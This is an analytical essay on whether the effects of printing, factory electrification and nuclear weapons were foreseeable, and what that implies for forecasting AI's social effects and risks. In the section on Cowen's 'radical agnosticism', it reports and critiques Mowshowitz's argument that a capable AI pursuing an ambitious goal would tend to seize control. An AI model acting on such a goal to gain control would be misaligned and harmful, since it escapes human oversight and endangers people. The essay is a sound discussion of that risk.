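| What happened | Date | Years after 1450 |
|---|---|---|
| First known printed arithmetic textbook, written for merchants | 1478 | 28 |
| Books cost about a third of their earlier price | 1500 | 50 |
| Martin Luther's theses begin the Reformation | 1517 | 67 |
| Luther's German New Testament | 1522 | 72 |
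| Copernicus publishes his sun-centred astronomy | 1543 | 93 |
| Thirty Years' War | 1618–1648 | 168–198 |
| First scientific journals | 1665 | 215 |

Printing did not cause all of these by itself, but its link to the Reformation is among the strongest. Before 1500, 72 per cent of printed books were in Latin. Luther's German pamphlets attacked church practices and made him the first best-selling author. Historians whom Dittmar cites doubt that the Reformation could have spread without the press.

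The link between printing and religious war is less direct. Catholics and Protestants fought in the Netherlands for much of the sixteenth century and across Germany in the Thirty Years' War. Parts of north-east Germany lost as much as 30 per cent of their people in that war. Printing had helped create the two sides, but princes and armies had their own reasons to fight. The war also damaged the book trade, and the output of German presses fell by about 80 per cent.

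Even people who had lived through the Reformation misjudged where printing was leading. Protestants celebrated Gutenberg's invention as a sign that the Antichrist would be defeated and the last days were near, Eisenstein writes, rather than as the start of an ever-growing store of knowledge.

### Did printing make cities grow?

Economists had found no sign that the press had affected national productivity or income. Dittmar looked at cities instead, and measured prosperity by population growth because few cities have usable wage records. Between 1400 and 1500, cities that acquired a press grew no faster than similar cities without one. Between 1500 and 1600, they grew about 20 percentage points more, after allowing for size, location, universities and political institutions.

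Printers might have chosen cities that were about to prosper. To test this, Dittmar needed something that affected which cities got a press but did not otherwise affect their growth, and he used distance from Mainz. Casting good type required a particular mixture of lead, tin and antimony, which only a few men in Mainz knew at first. Their apprentices carried the secret outwards, so nearby cities tended to get presses sooner. Distance from Mainz predicted a city's growth only after printing began. As a check, Dittmar tried distances from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and found no such effect.

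This method gave a much larger but much less certain estimate of 78 percentage points of extra growth over the century. The standard error is half the size of the estimate, so the 95 per cent range runs from almost no effect to a city three times as large as it would otherwise have been. Dittmar concludes that printing accounted for between 18 and 68 per cent of European city growth in the sixteenth century. That calculation assumes that printing cities did not grow at their neighbours' expense, although migration drove most city growth at the time. Whether a city had a press is also a crude measure, because some cities had a single printer with a local monopoly while others had several competing printers, according to an LSE summary of later research.

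The gains were concentrated in ports, where merchants could use what they learned from printed manuals on arithmetic, exchange rates and bookkeeping. Inland cities with presses had only a small advantage, which could have been due to chance. But the result for ports is based on only 16 ports that had adopted printing by 1500.

By 1500, fifty years after Gutenberg, the growth advantage of printing cities was too small to distinguish from chance, partly because the average city in the study had had its press for only about 24 years. An official with perfect population records who extrapolated from the measured advantage would have expected printing to have very little effect on city growth over the following century.

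### Unintended and unforeseen

In a RAND paper, *The Information Age and the Printing Press*, Dewar (1998) compared the press with the internet and argued that the unintended consequences of printing had dominated the intended ones. Dewar took two main examples from Eisenstein's earlier work. Erasmus wanted to correct the text of the Bible and reform the church from within, and Copernicus wanted to repair the old astronomy and help fix the calendar. Both had traditional aims, but printing let them compare many more texts than earlier scholars could. Erasmus ended up helping to prepare the way for a Protestant break with Rome, and Copernicus ended up rejecting the idea that the Earth was at the centre of the universe.

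In Dewar's account, the important effects of the printing press were not clear for more than a hundred years. Early presses spread old errors as readily as new discoveries, so Copernicus's astronomy reached readers alongside Dante's picture of the heavens. Over time, readers sent corrections to publishers, who improved the next edition, and knowledge began to accumulate. Botanists knew of about 600 plants in the Middle Ages and had catalogued some 6,000 by 1623.

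People can foresee an effect that nobody intends. No printer intended to divide Christendom, but the Archbishop of Mainz was trying to keep religious books in German away from lay readers 32 years before Luther's theses. Dewar's examples show that inventors and users had little control over printing's effects, but not that all of those effects were unforeseeable.

East Asia provides better evidence that the effects were hard to predict. Chinese printers had movable type by about 1045 and Koreans had metal type in the thirteenth century, but neither country went through an upheaval like Europe's. The reasons Dewar suggests include that Chinese needed thousands of characters and that Korean scholars kept using them even after their king introduced an alphabet in 1446. A European in 1450 who used Korea as a reference class would have predicted modest effects. The comparison is imperfect, because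 East Asian printers had no press like Gutenberg's and Chinese inks worked poorly with metal type. But if Dewar's reasons are right, the effects of movable type depended partly on a society's script and its scholars' habits, which nobody could have learned about by studying the equipment.

Dewar advised governments to leave the internet largely unregulated, because the countries that had regulated printing least had gained most. But those countries also differed from the others in many other ways, including religion and the strength of their central governments. Dewar spent four weeks on the paper and called it "speculation of the highest order". The paper also lists abuses of the early internet, including mass advertising, organised harassment and computer viruses. All of them later became more serious, but Dewar could list them in 1998 because they had already appeared on a small scale.

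### How far an observer could have seen

People predicted the direct effects of printing, such as cheaper books and more uniform texts. Some indirect effects followed from these in one step. If books became cheap, more children could have schoolbooks and more merchants could teach themselves accounting. If ordinary people could read religious works in their own language, some would disagree with their priests. Church officials predicted this disagreement and tried to prevent it.

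A careful observer in 1480 could have foreseen a little more by looking at past heresies. A church council had burned the Czech preacher Jan Hus in 1415, and his followers then fought Catholic armies for some fifteen years. The observer could have reasoned that another Hus would eventually appear, that presses would spread his writings faster than officials could burn them, and that war might follow. Few people seem to have said so. Most people therefore did not foresee the Reformation and the wars that followed it, although events of that kind were foreseeable.

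The observer could not have known that the challenge would begin in Wittenberg in 1517, that German princes would protect Luther, or that the split would be permanent. Those outcomes depended on people who had not yet been born. The effects on science were even harder to foresee. The observer might have guessed that scholars comparing several editions would find contradictions, but not what Copernicus would conclude from them, because, as Popper argued, people cannot predict future knowledge. No evidence available in 1450 would have shown that ports with presses would outgrow other ports.

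### Cowen's leap from printing to AI

The economist Tyler Cowen compared AI to printing in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, March 2023). He wrote that nobody at the start of printing "had any real idea of the changes it would bring", and that the same was true of fossil fuels. In his view, people can predict the short-term effects of a radical technology, though imperfectly, but nobody is good at predicting the medium or long term. Cowen therefore recommended "radical agnosticism" about AI, treating every specific scenario as unlikely, including those in which AI destroys humanity. He also warned that destruction is easier to imagine than how a changed society would hold together, so people who speculate for long tend to become pessimists.

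Cowen concluded that society should "take the plunge". He supported AI safety work and had funded some of it. He named the Wars of Religion as a possible harm from printing, but thought anyone replaying history would still choose to have the press.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because nobody has any idea how a situation will turn out, it will turn out fine. Alexander asked readers to imagine that astronomers had spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. People would not be reassured by having no idea what it would do.

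Alexander was unsure what the best version of Cowen's argument was, so he tried three. One starts from a low base rate of extinction, since humanity has survived every major invention so far. Alexander countered that whenever a more intelligent human species had appeared, it had wiped out its predecessor, which would give a base rate near 100 per cent. The fossil record doesn't clearly support that claim, but the example shows how much the base rate can depend on which past events are counted.

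In another version, extinction has a 1 per cent chance because it is only one of perhaps a hundred possible outcomes. Alexander replied that the outcomes on such a list are not equally likely or specific, and that anyone could lower the figure by inventing more outcomes. In the last version, a danger counts as zero until someone proves it. Alexander compared this with doctors who dismissed the idea that the new coronavirus could spread between people because nobody had yet studied the question.

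Alexander put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33 per cent and complained that Cowen gave no number. He also wrote that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50 per cent chance. That rule has the same weakness as counting scenarios. If all we know about a ball is that it is red, blue or green, the chance of red is a half if we count the options as "red" and "not red", but a third if we count the three colours. Ignorance alone does not produce a probability, so Alexander needs other arguments for his 33 per cent, and he gives none in his post. For the same reason, Cowen cannot conclude from ignorance alone that extinction is a "distant possibility".

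### Many routes to one outcome

A better argument supports part of Cowen's view. Someone in 1450 might have predicted that a German professor would attack the sale of pardons, that printers would spread the attack in German, that princes would protect him, that the church would split, and that the two sides would fight for thirty years. Even if each step had a 50 per cent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole prediction would have had only about a 3 per cent chance (0.5⁵) of coming true. Each uncertain step in a detailed prediction about AI lowers its probability in the same way, however convincing the step sounds.

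But many other stories could have ended in religious war, with a different preacher, grievance or country. If there were twenty such stories, each with a 3 per cent chance of coming true, and only one could come true, war would have been more likely than not. The odds of disaster depend on the combined odds of all the routes to it, so they can be high even when each route is unlikely.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who replied to Cowen, thinks most possible paths for AI end in disaster. He agreed with Cowen about almost every earlier technology and about the AI systems of early 2023, but he worried about AI that is more intelligent than people, works faster and can copy itself. He argued that someone will give such a system an ambitious goal, and that taking control will usually help it reach that goal, whatever the details. A printing press has no goals, which is the difference between tools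 and agents that Harari stressed. In response to Cowen's agnosticism, Mowshowitz also argued that someone who truly had no idea what was coming should expect to lose most of what people value, because most possible arrangements of the world contain little of it.

This last argument treats all possibilities as equally likely, which is the mistake Alexander found in Cowen. Developers train systems towards particular behaviour and can correct some of their failures, which makes some futures more likely than others. Mowshowitz's main argument is stronger because it does not depend on any one story. But it assumes that machines will seek control and that people will fail to stop them, and the history of printing cannot settle either prediction.

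Mowshowitz also doubted that nobody foresaw the effects of printing. He guessed that many people in the 1440s could have made good broad predictions, and noted that most Europeans could have lived between Gutenberg and Luther without noticing much change. The evidence partly supports him, since church officials had decades to see trouble coming, though their decrees did not prevent it. AI has spread much faster than presses did, so people may have less time to notice its early effects.

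Alexander's criticism applies to Cowen's claim that extinction is a distant possibility, but Cowen also gave other reasons for going ahead. He argued that the long period of slow technological change was ending anyway, that AI would bring immense benefits and might help with other dangers, and that China might build it first if the United States waited. *Thinking about Life with AI*, on the philosophy site Daily Nous, observed that it is itself a bold prediction to say AI will overturn most people's lives and be as unpredictable as fire or the press. Cowen's expectation that the good will considerably outweigh the bad is bolder still, because he also says that nobody can foresee the medium term.

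Mowshowitz accepted that AI development could not simply stop, but he would not board a plane that might not land safely just because he would have to fly someday. He would work on making planes safer first. Cowen's confidence that people would choose the press again also comes from living more than three centuries after the Thirty Years' War. Europe recovered from that war, and later generations could weigh the costs of printing against the benefits, which nobody could do after an extinction.

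## Electric power in factories and the argument from gradual diffusion

Printing spread across Europe within fifty years, but some of its effects took another century or more. Electricity took about forty years to transform American factories, and engineers debated its effects in print throughout. Writers who expect society to have time to adjust to AI often use those factories as a model, because electric motors worked well long before they made much difference to output.

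### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

Until the late nineteenth century, most factories got all their power from one steam engine or water wheel. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Every shaft turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory. The belts passed between floors through holes that also let fire spread.

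Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and manufacturers probably first used it to drive machinery the next year. At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms. Engineers in the early 1890s thought of electricity mainly as a way to bring in cheaper power from elsewhere, such as a dam upriver.

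Some factories then divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, was probably the first large one to use this "group drive", with 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. A department could stop its machines without stopping anyone else's, and the shafts could point in any direction. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with workshops in six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very awkward to run from one central shaft.

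"Unit drive" gave each machine its own motor and did away with the shafts. Managers could place machines in the order of the work, and cranes could travel through the space that belts had filled. But most engineers in the 1890s advised against unit drive except for the largest machines, because machines in a group rarely need full power at the same moment. A shared motor has to meet only their average load, plus a safety margin. Separate motors must each meet their own machine's peak, and together they often needed five to seven times the capacity of a shared one. Devine concludes that unit drive became the most common arrangement only after the First World War.

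His figures for American manufacturing show how long the benefits took to appear. The productivity columns are indexes, with 1879 as 100.

| Year | Electric share of power for machinery | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

### Why productivity rose so late

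In the twenty years when electricity went from almost nothing to more than half of factory power, output per hour grew by only 12 to 14 per cent a decade, and output per unit of capital fell. In the 1920s, output per hour rose by 72 per cent. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major groups of industries, so a few exceptional businesses cannot explain the change.

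Cheaper power could not have had such a large effect. Fuel or purchased electricity was only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of a product's cost, and group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent. Even at the top of both ranges, the saving was less than 1 per cent of the product's cost. Rearranging the factory brought much larger gains. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported that manufacturers who adopted electric drive often got 20 or 30 per cent more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers.

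Most owners still did not rebuild, because their old factories worked. In a 1990 article quoted in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023), the economic historian Paul David blamed the delay largely on the "unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". Many owners added motors to their existing equipment, which increased their capital without increasing output much. Owners who wanted to rebuild needed architects and engineers who knew how to design an electric factory, a skill they could learn only by building such factories. Toolmakers had to redesign their machines around motors. Electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914, when large regional utilities, largely free of regulation by town governments, cut their prices.

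Early productivity figures would have told a forecaster little about the eventual gain. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, points out that a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth only after it has passed the halfway mark in its spread. A simple model shows why. Let *s* be the share of output that comes from rebuilt factories, and *g* the fraction of labour and capital that a rebuilt factory saves on each unit of output. Then, compared with an industry of old factories,

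productivity = 1 ÷ (1 − *gs*)

If *s* follows a standard S-curve, it rises fastest at 50 per cent. Productivity growth peaks a little later, because each further saving is larger in proportion to the inputs that remain. If *g* is 0.3, the peak comes when *s* is about 54 per cent. When *s* is 5 per cent, productivity grows a sixth as fast as it does at the peak. Official figures for electric power also overstated how far the change had gone, because many of the motors were turning old shafts.

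Electricity was only one cause of the surge in American manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s industrial wages had risen by 50 to 70 per cent relative to general prices. Employers therefore had more reason to use workers efficiently, and David and Wright think that the new factories and the new labour market reinforced each other. By the end of the 1930s British factories were about as electrified as American ones, but British manufacturing never matched the American productivity growth of the 1920s. Someone who correctly predicted the spread of motors in both countries could still have been badly wrong about their effect on output.

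### What engineers foresaw

People knew from the start that electricity would light buildings, because Edison's companies were already selling electric light. Although electric light was obviously useful, it spread slowly, and only 3 per cent of American homes had it at the turn of the century. The Edison company also expected large profits from motors, because factories would use power by day and lamps would use it at night.

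Most manufacturers in the 1880s did not foresee that electric motors would change factory layouts, but a few specialists saw it early. In 1891 the engineer H. C. Spaulding urged factories to arrange their machines in groups with separate motors. In 1893 the General Electric salesman S. B. Paine offered a South Carolina textile mill seventeen ceiling-mounted motors, which would save floor space, reduce dirt and lower the risk of fire. The mill accepted his bid, although it was the most expensive. At a meeting in 1895, the engineer Oberlin Smith called the amount of power saved "a point of very little importance" next to the other advantages. Another speaker there predicted that small electric cranes would transform the handling of materials, and by 1912 engineers took the value of these cranes for granted.

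These people recognized the effects of electric power about 25 years before they appeared in the national statistics. They relied on what customers had found in practice, not on the design of a motor alone. Salesmen had promised lower coal bills, and customers then found other savings as well. Anyone who visited the first electric factories could have learned the same thing, so the effect on factory layout was foreseeable by the mid-1890s, although most manufacturers had not foreseen it in the 1880s.

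The dates were harder to predict. In 1904 the engineer G. S. Dunn was "perfectly confident" that even very small machines would soon have their own motors. In 1926 a General Electric engineer still thought it difficult to choose between group and unit drive without knowing all the details of a factory. One shoe factory in Maine used a motor to turn its old line shafts until 1962. David calls this kind of mistake "technological presbyopia", after the long-sightedness that comes with age, because enthusiasts see the distant benefits clearly but not the obstacles just ahead.

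Electricity's effects on housework also surprised people. In 1912 Edison told readers of *Good Housekeeping* that electricity would make the housewife a domestic engineer instead of a labourer. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that appliances made many chores lighter without giving housewives much more free time. Families came to expect cleaner clothes and homes, and housewives took over work that servants and commercial laundries had done. A survey of working hours in the first electric homes might have shown this, much as visits to the first electric factories showed the value of a new layout.

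### From dynamos to computers

David used the history of electricity to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. He noted that people in 1990 were as far from the first microprocessor as people in 1900 had been from the first practical light bulb. Productivity growth picked up later in the 1990s, and Pethokoukis writes that David "looked prescient".

David himself was more cautious about what the comparison could predict. By one measure, electric motors spread through American factories at 26.2 per cent a year from 1899 to 1914, and computers spread through the economy at 26.4 per cent a year from 1979 to 1997. Even so, he thought such matches were more likely coincidences than signs of a common cause. The history of electricity showed only that it was too early in 1990 to be disappointed by computers. Whether and when productivity would surge depended on choices that companies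 and governments had yet to make.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the argument from gradual diffusion to AI. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so calling AI normal does not mean its effects will be small. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They regard it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and reject the idea that it will determine its own future.

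Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation based on the essay, divides the process into four stages.

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Benchmark tests | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Innovation in products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Unreliability, and the need to learn from real use |
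| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Time to learn, and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

A model can do well on a test without being useful at work. Narayanan observes that AI can pass the bar exam but that lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions. Developers have to turn the model into a product that works reliably, and some problems appear only in use. The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman notes in Prospect that self-driving cars took far longer than people expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road. Similarly, hospital tools for predicting sepsis often failed when doctors tried them on real patients. Narayanan argues that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, so slow adoption also slows innovation.

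People then have to learn how to use the product. Narayanan cites a finding that about 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Finally, organisations have to change their structure and governments their laws. Narayanan's example of this stage is the electrification of factories.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up to *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that faster gains in capability would not remove the limits at later stages, because most of those limits lie outside the AI. American air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising, and a shortage of better computers is not the obstacle. If a project needs four years of research and six years of construction and official approval, it would still take six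 years even if the research were instant. In law, both sides can use AI to produce more documents without either gaining anything.

Narayanan's slides include a failed forecast by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan says this does not seem to be because radiologists still beat AI at any particular task. Hinton might therefore have been wrong about the jobs even if he was right about what deep learning could do.

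### Predictable effects and correctable effects

If AI changes society slowly, people might be able to predict its effects by watching them develop, or they might fail to predict them but still have time to correct them. An argument for one of these conclusions does not necessarily support the other, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept only that people will have time to respond.

Narayanan and Kapoor's guide describes the social effects of AI in three to five years as "anyone's guess", even if AI gains no new capabilities in that time. These effects come from how people and technology interact, so nobody can deduce them from the technology alone. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the spread of AI companions and the delusions of some chatbot users surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections by AI had not materialised. They had warned that chatbots might affect mental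 health, but they say that predicting which problems will emerge and how to avoid them is much harder.

Gradual diffusion lets them forecast how much will change in a given period, but not what will change. When supporters of faster timelines asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would be much like 2025. Their view of the longer term resembles Popper's. They write that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial world, but that trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile.

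Because Narayanan and Kapoor expect surprises, they recommend resilience, by which they mean the ability to adapt to harm that nobody predicted or prevented. In his slides, Narayanan suggests protecting a free press and fair labour markets, training workers, and teaching people how AI works. He also advises against trying to keep AI in a few hands, because he thinks this would make the shocks more sudden.

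Gradual change can be valuable even when everyone knows what is coming. *Too fast to adjust* (2026), an economic model of AI adoption, compares instant adoption with adoption at some slower speed *κ*. Instant adoption brings the benefits forward, but all the displacement also happens at once, and society has only a limited capacity to adjust. Write *B* for the benefits of the new technology before scaling by its size, *g* for the size of the gain, and *C* for the costs of adjustment. Slower adoption is better when

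*C*(instant) − *C*(*κ*) > *g* × [*B*(instant) − *B*(*κ*)]

The left side of the inequality is the adjustment cost that a society avoids by adopting the technology more slowly, and the right side is the benefit it gives up. If the gain from the technology is large enough, no slower pace is worthwhile. The inequality does not depend on surprise, so rapid adoption could still do harm even with better forecasts.

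### Software that reaches users at once

A factory owner had to buy motors and wait for a power line, whereas a company can release a new AI model to all its users in an afternoon. Anthropic (2025) reports that AI took two years to reach a level of adoption that the internet took about five years to reach. If software spreads this quickly, the history of electric motors may be a poor guide to the time available.

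Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having access to a capability is different from using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users tried one on any given day. They also dismiss the fact that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Curious people will try anything in the news, they argue, and a year later the total had apparently only doubled. Growth later picked up, however, and in October 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users.

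The guide also reports that use of thinking models later rose dramatically, when OpenAI introduced a system that chose the model automatically. This change to the product removed a limit that had seemed to depend on human habits, without users having to learn when to choose a thinking model. That suggests developers can remove some of the limits on early adoption quickly. But they cannot rewrite a hospital's procedures or a country's laws in the same way.

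Sarma and colleagues report the view that sign-ups are the wrong thing to measure, because earlier technologies transformed economies only once they were deeply integrated into work. They also give the reply that even a technology that later proves transformative would be expected to integrate slowly at first. Electricity had little visible effect on productivity for decades, so weak productivity figures in the first years of AI are poor evidence for either side.

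The comparison with factories works best for benefits that require reorganisation, but many harms do not require it. A student can hand in a chatbot's essay on the day the chatbot appears, while a school may need years to change how it sets and marks work. When individuals can cause a problem early but institutions must adapt to fix it, gradual diffusion would delay the remedy more than the harm.

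Narayanan and Kapoor partly acknowledge this. People who took up the internet in the 1990s had years to get used to it while computers became cheaper and connections faster. AI users get each new capability immediately and must keep deciding whether to adopt it. The guide says that losing this buffer makes diffusion feel dramatically faster and probably makes it slightly faster.

### Whether AI could do the reorganising

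Unlike an electric motor, a sufficiently capable AI might redesign the business that adopts it. Sarma and colleagues cite the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that highly capable systems could learn on the job, adapt to each organisation and solve the problems that held up their own deployment. An employer might give such a system a job as it would a new employee, without first redesigning the office around it.

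One cause of the delay in American factories was a shortage of people who knew how to design the new ones. AI could do a lot to ease such a shortage, since one copy's knowledge is available to every other copy. Britain's experience shows how borrowed knowledge can speed adoption. Britain was late to build a national power grid, building most of it between 1929 and 1933, yet its factories caught up with America's by the end of the decade. David and Wright attribute the speed to British firms being able to adopt a well-developed technology without repeating the pioneers' mistakes.

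AI would have less effect on the other causes. An owner with a serviceable factory would still have reason to keep it, and a utility would still need permission and money to build a power station. But these obstacles matter less in businesses that do mostly software and office work, because they have little machinery to wear out. New companies that start with AI can also avoid them, because they have no old way of working to protect. Similarly, the firms that adopted unit drive most readily were often building new factories. The argument for decades of delay is therefore much stronger for hospitals and power grids than for advertising or programming.

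The claim that AI must learn from real use also applies more to some fields than others. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the slow-timeline view, asks what would follow if nobody could develop human-level AI in an "ivory tower". In mathematics, at least, isolation from the everyday world has not been a great obstacle, because a computer can check whether a proof is right, so systems can practise without waiting for customers to try them. The claim is stronger for running schools, because no computer can check in advance whether a new approach will work.

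Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, replied to *AI as Normal Technology*. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, he was surprised that it barely mentioned recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. They answered that self-improvement would not produce superintelligence, because better technical design could not overcome the external obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI. In a footnote, though, they accept that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

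Alexander also disputed Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not forecast events such as elections meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software. He argued that evolution on the African savannah did not select for the best possible forecasters, so there was no reason to think people had reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability depends on training and tools, including AI, and is not fixed by biology. In chess, a machine gains a decisive advantage from enormous amounts of calculation, but they think forecasting is different, and that skilled teams already come close to the smallest error the available data allow.

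Alexander's point about evolution shows that there could be room for improvement, but not how much. Forecasting tournaments can measure that directly. The answer matters because, if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, more capable AI will do little to make its own social effects predictable.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply to the essay, accepts that benchmarks can mislead and that diffusion is slow in fields where safety matters, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's impact. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is hard to find a compromise between their view and that of *AI 2027*, because the two rest on different accounts of how technology changes society. They add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

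### Slow effects that nobody reverses

More time helps only if people notice the harm early enough to act. Suppose the damage takes 20 years to become lasting, people notice it after eight, and they need ten more to agree on a remedy and carry it out. They would finish with two years to spare. But a gradual harm can be harder to notice, and if people took 12 years to notice it, they would finish two years too late.

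The factory figures show that the effects of a slow change can be hard to see. For twenty years, an official tracking output per unit of capital would have seen it fall while electricity spread. The benefit was not visible in those statistics, and a harm could be missed just as easily. By the time the harm was plain, society might depend on the technology too much to change it easily, which is the dilemma Collingridge described.

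David's account of office computers gives a more recent example of a path that became hard to leave. In the 1970s companies began to buy machines built for particular tasks, such as word processing, but general-purpose personal computers replaced most of them during the 1980s. The new machines were more flexible, but David argues that they closed off other ways of organising office work that might have raised productivity more. The change took about a decade and was easy to see, yet few companies measured how long their office tasks took, so they had little way of knowing what they might be losing. Without those figures, David did not conclude that the change was a mistake.

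Air traffic control is also a less reassuring example than Narayanan and Kapoor intend, because an institution that takes decades to adopt a useful technology may take as long to abandon a harmful one. The procedures that delay AI's effects would then also delay the response to them, and resilience would require institutions that correct mistakes faster than they adopt new tools.

Narayanan and Kapoor want much better measurement of what is already happening. They plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into an early-warning system that detects when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. That could warn people of a sudden change, but it would do less to reveal a gradual one, such as workers losing a skill because they have relied for years on a system whose capabilities have barely changed. Detecting that loss would require testing the workers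 as well as the AI.

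## Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons went from a laboratory finding to the destruction of a city in less than seven years, while engineers had about forty years to watch electric power change American factories. Chemists in Berlin split uranium atoms in December 1938, and an American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Speed alone did not prevent accurate forecasting, since several people who thought about the bomb in advance understood the weapon very well. They made their worst mistakes about what governments and the public would do.

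### The bomb on paper

In 1939 many physicists doubted that anyone could build a uranium bomb. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons, which can split others in a chain reaction. But 99.3 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which absorbs too many of the neutrons. Mixing the uranium with water slows the neutrons and makes them more effective, but a bomb that worked this way would burst before it released much more energy than an ordinary explosive.

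Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, considered what would happen if someone separated out the other 0.7 per cent, uranium-235. In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940), they told the British government that this isotope would make a "super-bomb". They reasoned that almost every neutron that hit a uranium-235 nucleus would split it, so the reaction would need no water and would run thousands of times faster.

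The lump of uranium has to be large enough for neutrons to split nuclei faster than they escape through its surface. Frisch and Peierls calculated that the radius *r* of the smallest such sphere was 0.8 times the distance a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus. They took that distance to be 2.6 centimetres and the density *ρ* to be 15 grams per cubic centimetre, so *r* was 2.1 centimetres and

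critical mass = (4/3)π*r*³*ρ* ≈ 600 grams

Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, gives the modern figure as about 46 kilograms and traces the error to an overestimate of how readily neutrons split uranium-235. The true radius is only about four times the one Frisch and Peierls calculated, but mass grows with the cube of the radius, so their answer was nearly 80 times too small. They had named the critical size as their one real uncertainty and warned that a larger one would make the bomb harder to build. They thought separating enough uranium might take several months at best. The United States needed until the summer of 1945 and spent about $2 billion on the whole project.

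Frisch and Peierls predicted the effects more accurately. They expected an explosion equal to 1,000 tons of dynamite that would probably destroy the centre of a big city. The Hiroshima bomb was about fifteen times as powerful. They predicted that radioactive material would drift with the wind and kill people several miles away, and that weaker doses would cause harm only later. Since no shelter would protect a population, they thought the best reply to a German bomb would be "a counter-threat with a similar bomb", an argument for deterrence made five years before the first atomic bomb existed.

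Frisch and Peierls were less successful at predicting governments' decisions. They thought a bomb might be unsuitable for Britain to use because of the number of civilians it would kill, but in July 1945 Britain consented to its use against Japan. They also feared that Germany would build a bomb, but it never came close.

### The race that followed

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory tried to predict what would happen once the world knew about the bomb. *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) warned that without international control an arms race would begin in earnest no later than "the morning after our first demonstration". It said other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and eight to ten to draw level.

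The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had expected it to take up to twenty years, and in the summer of 1949 the CIA still thought 1953 the most likely date. Franck and colleagues made a better forecast by asking what the United States could keep from others. They noted that Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts in 1940, and that a country covering a fifth of the Earth's land was unlikely to lack uranium. The Soviet Union also had help from spies, including Klaus Fuchs, who worked with Peierls at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb.

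The Carnegie Endowment's *Nuclear Time Capsule* (2005) calls the report a prescient warning. That is a fair description of its account of the arms race, but other parts were less accurate. Franck and colleagues expected bombs equal to 20,000 tons of TNT "ten years hence", but the first test explosion reached that size five weeks after the report. They doubted that Americans would support using such a weapon on civilians, but a Gallup poll in August 1945 found 85 per cent in favour of the bombings. They also thought the race would probably lead to war, because each side would be tempted to strike first. They recommended studying how to disperse the population of American cities.

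No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so Frisch and Peierls's idea of a counter-threat has held up better so far. But that record cannot show whether nuclear war was always unlikely or the world was lucky, for the same reason that Tetlock's forecasts of nuclear use were hard to score.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

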